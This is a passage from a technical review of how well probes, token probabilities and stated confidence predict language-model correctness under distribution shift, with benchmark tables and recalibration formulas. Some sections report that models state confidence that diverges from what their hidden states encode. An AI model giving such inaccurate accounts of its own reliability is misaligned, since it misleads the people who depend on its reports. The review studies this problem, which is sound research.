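Experiments by Orgad and colleagues support this explanation. They let models answer freely, then used a second model to find the tokens that contained the actual answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. One of their untrained scores takes the lowest value among the tokens. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, restricting this score to the answer tokens raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.71 on mathematics problems, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.53 on Winobias, a test of how models resolve pronouns. The method also needs an answer that appears in one place, so it doesn't suit summaries, which make several claims, any of which could be wrong.

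Paraphrases are also a bigger problem for longer answers, because there are many more acceptable ways to write a 40-word summary than a name. Methods that compare several sampled answers for similarity should be less affected, but in ProbeDrift the best of them reached only 0.10 on Llama's long answers and 0.07 on Gemma's.

Noise in the grades pushes every readout's score towards zero, so poor grading may have lowered all of these figures. One of ProbeDrift's authors judged 50 pairs of news summaries, and AlignScore's agreement with those judgements was only 0.32, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. For the short answers in SciQ and TriviaQA, agreement was 0.84. But the in-domain probe still reached a PRR of 0.32 with the same summary grades, so a readout can predict them to some extent. When GPT-5 graded Llama's long answers instead, the shifted probes had PRRs of 0.08 to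 0.14, still a small fraction of what they reach on short answers. A later section covers using GPT-5's grades in training as well.

### New benchmarks and new programming languages

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (November 2026) covers a very different task, in which the readouts predict whether a model's verdict on a program it has written is right. One of its shifts is between LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The study tested both directions, so its results can be arranged like ProbeDrift's, with the same test programs across each row. All figures are AUROC.

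| Model and test benchmark | Probe trained on the same benchmark | Probe trained on the other benchmark | Token probability of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.669–0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.552–0.555 |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.544–0.569 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 0.507 | 0.478 | 0.597–0.598 |

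The token probability has a small range because its only adjustable setting is a temperature, which the researchers chose on the training benchmark. In three of the four rows, the probe beats the token probability when trained on the benchmark it is tested on and trails when trained on the other. In the fourth row, it trails in both cases. The largest change is on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, where the probe goes from leading by 0.26 to trailing by 0.07.

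On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder's token probability scores 0.552, ahead of the transferred probe, which is at chance level with 0.480. But a score of 0.552 is too low to be much help to a programmer deciding which verdicts to check. Token probability is also much weaker here than on LiveCodeBench, where it reaches 0.67. It avoids the loss from mismatched training data, but some verdicts are still harder for it to rank.

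A change of programming language hurts the probes less. The researchers used the same set of problems in Python, C++ and Java, and no test problem had appeared in training in any language. Averaged over the six combinations of training and test language, the AUROC of Qwen3-Coder's probe falls from 0.76 to 0.67, while that of the token probability stays at 0.64. This cuts the probe's lead from 0.12 to about 0.03. The probe still leads in the four combinations where it was trained on C++ or Java, but trails in the two where it was trained on Python. On gpt-oss-20b the probe keeps a larger lead, 0.668 to 0.536, mostly because the token probability is so weak. A probe restricted to the part of the hidden state that controls Qwen3-Coder's verdict keeps an AUROC of 0.73 across languages.

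The probe's lead is less secure when the task is to predict whether the program itself passes its tests. The token score here is the probability of "Yes", a form of P(True), and it is a stronger baseline. Across languages, Qwen3-Coder's probe drops from 0.878 to 0.790 while the token score barely changes, from 0.759 to 0.755, and the remaining gap of 0.035 is not statistically significant. On gpt-oss-20b, both score 0.69. When a Qwen3-Coder probe trained on BigCodeBench is applied to programs from LiveCodeBench, it scores 0.697, compared with 0.815 for the token score.

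Much of this performance again comes from recognising hard problems. In comparisons between programs for the same problem, no method exceeded 0.64 after a change of language, and the token score did best on Qwen3-Coder, with 0.629. Either readout could help someone decide which problems need testing, but would be little help in picking the best of ten candidate programs.

### Hallucination detectors near chance

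Some detectors perform close to chance when the data change. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise text and describe structured data using supplied material. They tested the detectors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe fell from an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD. The other four detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. Detectors moved from one RAGTruth task to another scored between 0.45 and 0.65.

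The fall looks smaller once the starting score is corrected for differences between tasks. In RAGTruth, 86% of Llama-2-7B's descriptions of structured data contained a hallucination, compared with about half of its answers and summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flagged every response to a structured-data prompt and no others. Its AUROC was 0.71, equal to that of one published detector and only slightly below the best. Within a single task, the logistic-regression probe had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69. Much of the probe's apparent skill therefore came from telling the tasks apart, which is easy because the structured-data prompts are in JSON, a computer format. Telling tasks apart doesn't help on a dataset with only one task.

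This study is good evidence that detectors can fail under shift, but weaker evidence that token probabilities then overtake them. Its transfer tests compare the detectors only with one another, so they don't show whether token probabilities would have done better on the same SQuAD answers.

### A probe that works in another language

The best candidate for a counterexample is *Shared Doubt*, in which Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and applied it to other languages without further training. They used parallel translations of real search queries from MKQA and exam questions from Global-MMLU, keeping only the exam questions that can be answered without a list of options. The probe uses a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the answer.

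The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-8B. The first column is for a probe trained on the test language. Its values are the French probe's AUROC plus the shortfall Kyriakou and colleagues report, and are accurate to within about 0.01.

| Test questions | Probe trained on the test language | Probe trained on French | Length-normalised sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, MKQA | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
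| Spanish, Global-MMLU | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Russian, MKQA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Russian, Global-MMLU | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Japanese, MKQA | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Japanese, Global-MMLU | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In Spanish, the French probe loses very little performance and stays ahead of sequence probability. In Japanese, it falls behind on both datasets, and on MKQA it drops from well above sequence probability to well below. In Russian, it stays ahead on one dataset and falls behind on the other. So sequence probability can overtake the probe when the language changes, but this depends on how different the new language is from French.

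The shift is mild, which helps explain the Spanish result. The questions are the same ones in translation, they call for the same kind of short answer, and the hidden states in a model's middle layers are known to be similar for the same content in different languages. ProbeDrift's shifts change the subject or the task, so less of what a probe has learned still applies.

Whether token probabilities overtake probes depends on the choice of token score as much as on the language. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.30 on the Spanish MKQA questions, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Its best result in the three languages was 0.60. The French probe beat P(True) in all three languages, including Japanese.

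The French probe also had a lower ECE than sequence probability in all six tests (0.16 to 0.42, compared with 0.56 to 0.62), but Kyriakou and colleagues did not recalibrate either score.

### Token probabilities can degrade too

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (August 2026) shows what can happen to token probabilities when the test data change. Zheng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to list the people, organisations and places in a sentence as JSON, using about 1,000 sentences from company filings with the US securities regulator. They then tested it on other filings, financial news and general tweets, and measured how well several untrained confidence scores separated correct entities from wrong ones.

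| Score | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Probability of the entity's own tokens | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

Both rows show AUROC, and both scores use length-normalised token probabilities from the same outputs. The whole-output score is better on filings and worse on everything else. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the brackets, labels and quotation marks of the JSON format, which dilute the score. Once the model has learned the format, it gives these tokens a probability near 1 regardless of the input sentence. On tweets, the average whole-output score stayed above 0.9 even when the entities were wrong. The same effect occurs in long prose answers, though the outputs here are short. With a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters, the AUROC of the whole-output score fell similarly, from 0.764 on filings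 to 0.637 on tweets, but Zheng and colleagues trained this model only once.

The decline made the scores less useful for filtering out errors. On filings, keeping only the 40% of sentences with the highest entity scores cut the share with an error from 34% to below 2%. On financial news, keeping a small share of the sentences lowered the error rate from 59% to between 15% and 25%. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score isolated a usefully large group of sentences safe to keep.

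This result doesn't show that token probabilities do worse than probes, because Zheng and colleagues didn't test any probes on the tweets. They had also fine-tuned the language model on filings, whereas the researchers in ProbeDrift and the code study didn't fine-tune theirs. Fine-tuning ties a model's token probabilities to a particular kind of text, much as training ties a probe to its examples, so MSP is unaffected by the choice of training data only if the model hasn't been fitted to one domain. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the AUROC of a fine-tuned BERT classifier's own confidence fell even more, from 0.92 on filings to 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets.

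### Why earlier papers disagree

Several papers had reported that probes hold up well on new data. To find out why, Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on probes from 2024 onwards. Three had no out-of-domain test. Of the other 13, about half tested only one kind of shift, and no two used the same combination of datasets.

The choice of baselines seems to explain part of the disagreement. In seven of the 13 papers, the proposed method beat every baseline on average after a shift. Four of these seven, including the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, had no strong baseline that used token probabilities. Four of the other six papers had such a baseline. These numbers are small, but they fit the ProbeDrift results, which show that a new probe can easily beat older probes after a shift and still lose to MSP, which needs no training.

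Near shifts also give more favourable results than far ones. In ProbeDrift, only one trained method beat MSP after a shift. It did so when trained on many datasets and tested on a held-out one, the same setup used in the paper that introduced it. On Llama's short answers, its PRR is 0.59 in that setting but −0.14, worse than chance, when it is trained on a single dataset of the same task. Whether the method appears robust therefore depends on which of these tests is run.

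Some papers also differ in what the probe scores. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on 10,000 examples, with a label for each name or other entity in a long text, and reported that it transferred well. When Stacey and colleagues applied it to whole answers from Llama, it had a PRR of 0.38 on short answers, below MSP's 0.57, and −0.02 on long ones. The two findings are compatible because Obeso and colleagues built the probe to find a false name inside a paragraph, while ProbeDrift used it to rank whole answers.

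## Does verbalized confidence overtake probes when the data change?

Stated confidence usually does not overtake probes. In most tests on unfamiliar data, it is further from the model's real accuracy than a probe's estimate is, and it ranks answers no better. The claim that untrained readouts overtake probes out of domain therefore fits token probabilities on short answers much better than stated confidence. Stated confidence does sometimes win on calibration, either because the model's accuracy on the new data happens to be about the same as the confidence it always outputs, or because developers have trained it to output calibrated numbers.

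### New sets of factual questions

The largest gaps come from Xi and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-14B with a probe trained on TriviaQA.

| Test set | Answers correct | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Answers with a usable stated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-domain) | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 98% |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 90% |
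| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 72% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 85% |

The probe also had the better Brier score on every set, and it did better in every comparison on a second reasoning model, Ministral-3-8B. On EntityQuestions, the stated scores ranked answers about as well as they did on TriviaQA, but they were far too high.

The missing scores could distort this comparison if the answers without a score were unusual, so Xi and colleagues checked in two ways. First, they kept only the questions for which every method they compared had at least five usable scores out of ten. Then they kept all the answers and counted each missing score as 0, which helps the stated scores if most of the unscored answers are wrong. The stated scores' average ECE over the four datasets was 0.449 in the first check and 0.408 in the second. The probe's was about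 0.05 in both.

The probe's ECE of 0.014 on EntityQuestions is partly luck. About 40 combinations of layer and regularisation did almost equally well on the TriviaQA validation data, and the worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions and 0.164 on NQ-open. A developer could easily have picked one of those, but even they are much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

Xi and colleagues also recalibrated the stated scores on TriviaQA to see how much of the probe's lead came from its graded answers. They used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from score to accuracy. This cut the stated scores' ECE on TriviaQA to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. On the three other datasets, their average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.274, but the probe's average is 0.056. Graded answers can therefore explain the probe's lead in calibration on TriviaQA, but not its lead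 on the other datasets.

Token probability did worst, with an average AUROC of 0.59 over the three new datasets, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence and 0.81 for the probe. ProbeDrift found the reverse for short answers. One likely reason is that Qwen3-14B's final line mostly copies an answer from its working. The shift is also small, because all four datasets contain short factual questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

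### Forecasts about unfamiliar news

The stated probabilities of the forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* are much harder for a probe to beat. They matched the probe's ranking performance in-domain, and the study then tested both on questions from two other news sources.

| Questions from | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|
| The training sources | 0.093 | 0.044 |
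| Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 |

The probe still outperformed the stated probabilities when the data changed, but by a smaller margin. On Sky Sports, the probe's ECE rose by almost half while that of the stated probabilities hardly changed, even though the Sky Sports prompts lacked the retrieved news articles that most training prompts contain. On Al Jazeera, the probe's ECE was 0.140, three times its in-domain value and too high for anyone who needs to act on the probabilities without adjusting them. The stated probabilities also lost most of their ability to rank forecasts on Al Jazeera, where their AUROC was 0.587.

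These stated probabilities are much better calibrated than Qwen3-14B's trivia scores. The model that gave them was trained for forecasting, and it was told in the prompt that its probabilities would be scored with the Brier score. Two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, did worse on similar questions without a change of source. Their stated probabilities had ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255, compared with 0.054 and 0.102 for probes on the same models. The probes also ranked forecasts better, by about 0.1 AUROC. For GLM-4.7-Flash, part of that lead may arise because the probe could detect answers the model had already drafted in its reasoning. Among the 423 forecasts without such a draft, the lead was 0.055 and its confidence interval included zero.

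### Judges on hard and easy comparisons

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found a clear case in which stated confidence outperforms a probe. They studied language models that act as judges, whose verdicts developers use to train and rank other models. The judge is given a question and two responses, writes out its reasoning and picks the better response. Their probe, a linear regression on the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, predicted whether the verdict was right. They trained it on 4,000 comparisons, half with a known correct response and half with a human preference.

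Radharapu and colleagues then tested the probe on two datasets it had not been trained on. JudgeBench pairs correct with incorrect responses to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. RewardBench consists largely of ordinary chat and is easier. The J1 models in the table are versions fine-tuned to act as judges.

| Judge | JudgeBench: verdicts correct | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | RewardBench: verdicts correct | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
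|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55% | 0.188 | 0.119 | 74% | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| J1-Llama 8B | 55% | 0.263 | 0.135 | 84% | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| Llama 70B | 64% | 0.145 | 0.077 | 89% | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| J1-Llama 70B | 67% | 0.155 | 0.074 | 94% | 0.078 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 32B | 80% | 0.107 | 0.059 | 94% | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1-Qwen 32B | 78% | 0.113 | 0.048 | 94% | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| Llama Scout | 58% | 0.131 | 0.077 | 62% | 0.067 | 0.088 |
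| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 0.127 | 0.126 | 92% | 0.019 | 0.192 |

The probe has a lower ECE than verbalized confidence for all eight judges on JudgeBench, though the difference is very small for gpt-oss-20b. On RewardBench, verbalized confidence has the lower ECE for all eight. The probe was not trained on either dataset, so a change of data alone does not determine which method has the lower ECE.

A judge's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than the ECE. On RewardBench, J1-Llama 8B was right 84% of the time and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, so it must have stated about 84% on average. The same calculation for JudgeBench gives an average of at most 81%, and probably not much less, because its stated scores there were generally too high. The judge therefore stated roughly the same average confidence on both datasets, although its accuracy was 29 points lower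 on JudgeBench. Its confidence was well calibrated on RewardBench because its accuracy there happened to match the confidence it usually states.

Radharapu and colleagues attribute the probe's poor result on RewardBench to its giving high confidence to fewer verdicts, though those verdicts were more often right. They argue that this suits medicine or law, where a confident error is harmful. The probe's low confidence could also come from its training data. J1-Llama 8B was right on only 54% to 72% of the verdicts in each part of that dataset, which is closer to its accuracy on JudgeBench than on RewardBench. A probe that has learned an average near 60% will give confidence scores that are too low for a judge that is right 84% of the time.

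The probe's calibration also depends on its training objective. The main probe minimises the Brier score. Radharapu and colleagues tried cross-entropy instead, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. For Llama 70B, this lowered the ECE from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench, where the probe's confidence had been too low, but raised it from 0.062 to 0.218 on JudgeBench, where its confidence had been about right. (These results come from a separate set of runs, so the figures for the Brier-trained probe don't match the table.)

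The probe and stated confidence ranked verdicts almost equally well on JudgeBench, with average AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.60 across seven judges. On gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was ahead by 0.02. Neither is good at identifying wrong verdicts. The probe's lower ECE therefore comes mainly from its lower confidence estimates. The average probability of the judges' tokens had an AUROC close to chance on most of these models, as expected when the output is a long piece of reasoning.

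### Confidence before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared a simple question-only probe with the model's own stated chance of answering correctly, on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the last-token hidden states of the TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for those it answered incorrectly, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. A new question's score depends on how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The score is not a probability, so the study measured AUROC and not calibration.

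| Test questions | Probe, mean of six models | Stated, mean of six models | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Stated, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-domain) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
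| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

On the three factual datasets outside TriviaQA, the probe beat stated confidence for every model. It also did well on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, but it failed on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. Stated confidence was hardly better there, so neither readout was much use for most models.

Stated confidence won only three of the 30 out-of-domain comparisons, and two of those were on Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model. On simple arithmetic, this model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, higher than any probe reached on that dataset. On GSM8K it had 0.60, while the probe was at chance. This fits the evidence from in-domain tests that stated confidence improves in stronger models, but it comes from only one model, and all six models tested date from January 2025 or earlier. On several datasets,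 the probe also did better on Llama 3.3 70B than on most of the smaller models, so a bigger model helps probes too.

### Why stated confidence goes wrong

Models asked for their confidence tend to state high, round numbers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models, including GPT-4, to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the numbers were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may have been imitating how people talk about confidence. On GSM8K, answers at each level of stated confidence were correct much less often than the number implied.

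This habit is enough to explain much of the rise in ECE when the data change. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its ECE is the gap between 0.9 and its accuracy. With Qwen3-14B's accuracies, that would be 0.17 on TriviaQA, 0.46 on NQ-open, 0.63 on EntityQuestions and 0.83 on SimpleQA-Verified. The actual figures were 0.18, 0.44, 0.53 and 0.66. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence was lower on the harder questions, but not by nearly enough. A recalibration curve fitted on TriviaQA doesn't solve the problem, because a stated 90% corresponds to a different accuracy on each dataset.

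When a model states only a few different confidence values, its answers are also harder to rank, because tied scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC within 0.002 of chance on four of the six datasets, which is what would happen if the model gave nearly every question the same number.

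Training gives models little incentive to state their confidence accurately. Xi and colleagues point out that developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward for correct answers alone. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt gets no more reward than a wrong answer.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the model's hidden states. In their main analysis, they gave the base Qwen2.5-7B model one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that asked only how likely it was to answer correctly. They fitted a linear probe to the hidden states from each prompt. One probe predicted how often the model answered a question correctly over repeated attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. In the best layers, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the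 variation on test questions and the stated-confidence probe explained 85%.

They then compared the two probes' weights, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains usable information about its own accuracy but doesn't draw on it when it states its confidence as a number.

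They also showed that the stated-confidence direction affects the confidence the model writes. They estimated the direction a second way, as the difference between hidden states when the model stated high and low confidence on the same question, and added multiples of it to the hidden states while the model wrote its number. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. A direction found on mathematics also changed stated confidence on trivia. The exact sizes of these effects are less certain, because the unsteered average for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA is 48% in one experiment and 24% in another.

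The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than the steering. Two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and many other sets of weights would predict about as well as the ones a linear probe learns. Miao and Ungar addressed this by comparing ten directions for each quantity, and found an average angle of 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random directions.

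Probes with perpendicular weights can still make related predictions. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and one that uses only the second will have perpendicular weights but identical outputs. A cosine near 0 is therefore compatible with Qwen3-14B's stated scores ranking answers fairly well, as they did on three of the four datasets that Xi and colleagues used. A model's words and hidden states also agree in some extreme cases. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, when models replied "I don't know", the probe had typically given the question a very low score, lower than for questions the models tried and got wrong.

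Miao and Ungar report a stronger effect when one prompt asks for both a confidence and a solution. They compared the difference in hidden states between high and low stated confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two reached +0.26 when the prompt asked for confidence alone, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. They call this "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt asks for the confidence first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request for both tasks must be enough to produce the effect.

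It is also unclear how widely the effect applies. If models that gave an answer and a confidence together were generally more confident when wrong than when right, the AUROC of their stated confidence would be below 0.5. Xi and colleagues asked for both in one reply and found an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, but they used a larger reasoning model that stated its confidence after reasoning. Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

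### Models trained to state calibrated confidence

If a lack of training is part of the problem, models trained to state their confidence should compete better with probes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests this on mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO, which rewards the reasoning for reaching correct answers and separately rewards the stated confidence for being calibrated. The probe was trained on about 4,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The test used 580 attempts at problems from AIME and AMC, two harder American competitions.

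On the new data, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 after isotonic regression compared with 0.143. The study estimates the difference at 0.040 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.074), which is larger than the 0.018 gap between those figures but also favors stated confidence. This advantage depended on recalibration, and the study mentions no such step for the probe. Recalibrated stated confidence could also beat the probes on ECE for MATH-500, which is in-domain here, so the change of data did not cause the advantage. The probe remained the best at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929, followed by the probability of the tokens in the whole response, with 0.865.

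Xi and colleagues found a second case where verbalized confidence did better, this time on multiple-choice questions. They trained a version of Qwen3-14B to state calibrated confidence on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, using a method described in a later section. They then tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options.

| Readout | ECE, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
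| Stated confidence, original model | 0.085 | 0.127 | 0.697 |
| Probe, original model | 0.030 | 0.089 | 0.828 |
| Stated confidence, trained model | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

Here the trained model's stated confidence beats the probe on both calibration and ranking, without recalibration. The shift is mild, since both datasets contain exam questions on similar subjects.

The result was different for open factual questions, where the models were trained on TriviaQA. The best version by Xi and colleagues had an average ECE of 0.099 on the three new datasets, far better than the original model's 0.542 but worse than the probe's 0.056. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final confidence score, had an ECE of 0.125 on the same datasets. ConfTuner's average AUROC of 0.815 was level with the probe's 0.814, so a model trained to state its confidence in text could rank its answers to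 these questions as well as a probe, though Xi and colleagues ran ConfTuner only once.

Training also has a drawback, because it makes stated confidence depend, as a probe does, on a particular set of graded answers. The version with an ECE of 0.099 on new questions had an ECE of 0.012 on TriviaQA, so its error grew about eightfold when the data changed. The original model's error started much higher and roughly tripled.

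## When a probe still ranks answers well, are its probabilities still right?

A probe that still ranks answers well on new data often gives inaccurate probabilities. It can keep answers in much the same order while its probabilities become nearly all too high or nearly all too low. Adding one constant on the right scale can sometimes correct them, but finding that constant requires graded answers from the new data. Almost all the evidence that token probabilities outperform probes on new data concerns ranking, so it doesn't establish which is better calibrated.

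### When fewer answers are correct

In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 answers were correct. The probe gave 0.8 to 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones, and 0.2 to the rest. Now suppose only 20 of 100 new answers are correct, but the probe still gives 0.8 to 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones.

| Score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Share correct before | Share correct now |
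|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 64 | 20% | 5.9% |

AUROC stays at 0.8 because it depends only on how scores are distributed within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. ECE rises from 0 to 0.32 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.141 = 0.19.

The Brier score stays at 0.16 because correct and incorrect answers have the same mean squared error in this example. But a constant score of 0.2 for every answer would now also get 0.16, whereas the best constant got 0.25 before. The probe therefore no longer beats a constant on Brier score, even though it ranks answers as well as it did before.

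Bayes' theorem gives the repair. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, its odds are p / (1 − p), and

odds given the score = overall odds × P(score | correct) / P(score | incorrect)

Only the overall odds have changed, from 50:50 to 20:80. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With π for the old share of correct answers and π′ for the new one, the correction is

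new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π′ / (1 − π′)) − log(π / (1 − π))

Here the correction is log(0.25) − log(1) = −1.386. It moves a score of 0.8 from log-odds of 1.386 to 0, which is a probability of 0.5. It moves a score of 0.2 from log-odds of −1.386 to −2.773, which is a probability of 0.059. Both probabilities now match the table, so the ECE returns to 0. The Brier score falls to 0.118, and the AUROC is still 0.8.

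*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends estimating the new share of correct answers from 50 to 200 labelled examples. With 50 examples, of which about 20% are correct, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points. An estimate one standard error too high, 26%, would turn the 0.8 into 0.58 instead of 0.5, which is still much better than leaving it at 0.8.

Temperature scaling, a common alternative, would not help here. It divides every score's log-odds by the same number, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. In this example, 80 of the 100 answers are still on the expected side of 0.5, so the usual fitting method would leave the scores at 0.8 and 0.2.

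### When the hidden states move

The probabilities can also go wrong when the share of correct answers stays the same. In a logistic-regression probe, w·h + b is the log-odds. Suppose a new prompt format adds the same vector d to every hidden state. The log-odds become

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

so every answer moves by the same amount, w·d. If that amount is 1.386 and half of the answers are still correct, the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.5. The two groups are still correct 80% and 20% of the time, so the AUROC is still 0.8, but the ECE is 0.22.

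The formula based on the share of correct answers would give a correction of 0 here, because that share hasn't changed. It is safer to grade a sample of the new answers and choose the constant that makes the average probability equal to the accuracy. This method fixes both examples and amounts to Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1.

Real hidden states rarely all move by the same vector. If some move further along w than others, the order of the answers changes too, and recalibrating with an increasing curve can't restore it. In the extreme case, half of the answers in each group are correct, and recalibration can only give every answer 0.5, the calibrated but useless score from the earlier example.

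These errors can be large. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a probe on a video-language model, meant to signal when the system has seen enough of a video to answer. The probe's ECE is between 0.10 and 0.14 in-domain but 0.81 on an external benchmark. On that benchmark, its verdicts are right 14% of the time with the original cut-off and 87% of the time with one chosen on the new data. The 87% is weak evidence that the ranking survived, because if the probe gave nearly every case the same verdict at the original cut-off, always giving the opposite verdict would be right about 86% of the time.

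The same study also tried methods that need no new labels. One estimates the share of positive cases in the new data from how many the probe classifies as positive, but that count depends on the same cut-off that has failed on the new data. But using new labels made accuracy slightly worse where the share of positive cases already matched the earlier data.

### From trivia to arithmetic

Kadavath and colleagues found this split between ranking and calibration in 2022. Their predictor uses only the question to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Its training target was the share of correct answers among 30 samples. The table compares two 52-billion-parameter versions, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

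| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia version was well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on the other tasks, where it was mostly underconfident. This was clearest on arithmetic, where it ranked questions very well but had a Brier score almost five times that of the version trained on all four tasks. Much of this gap probably came from the scale of its probabilities. On story completion, it gave nearly every question a low score, and both ranking and calibration failed. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than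 the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

Training on more varied data improved calibration on GSM8K but turned the underconfidence into overconfidence, so a developer can't assume that a probe's scores on new data need raising. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the Brier scores for GSM8K are hard to interpret because the model gets most of those questions wrong. They fine-tuned the whole language model, so these results are only indirect evidence about a probe on an unchanged model.

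*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to predict whether a security filter's decision is correct and tests them on 13 datasets held out of training. The models' AUROC stays high, but even the best has an average ECE of 0.206.

### A trivia probe on mathematics

The best example for a probe on a current type of model comes from Xi and colleagues, who applied their TriviaQA probe to Qwen3-14B's answers on MATH-500 without mathematical training data or recalibration. Both readouts below cover the 70% of answers for which the model gave a readable confidence score.

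| Readout | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.864 | 0.398 | 0.236 |
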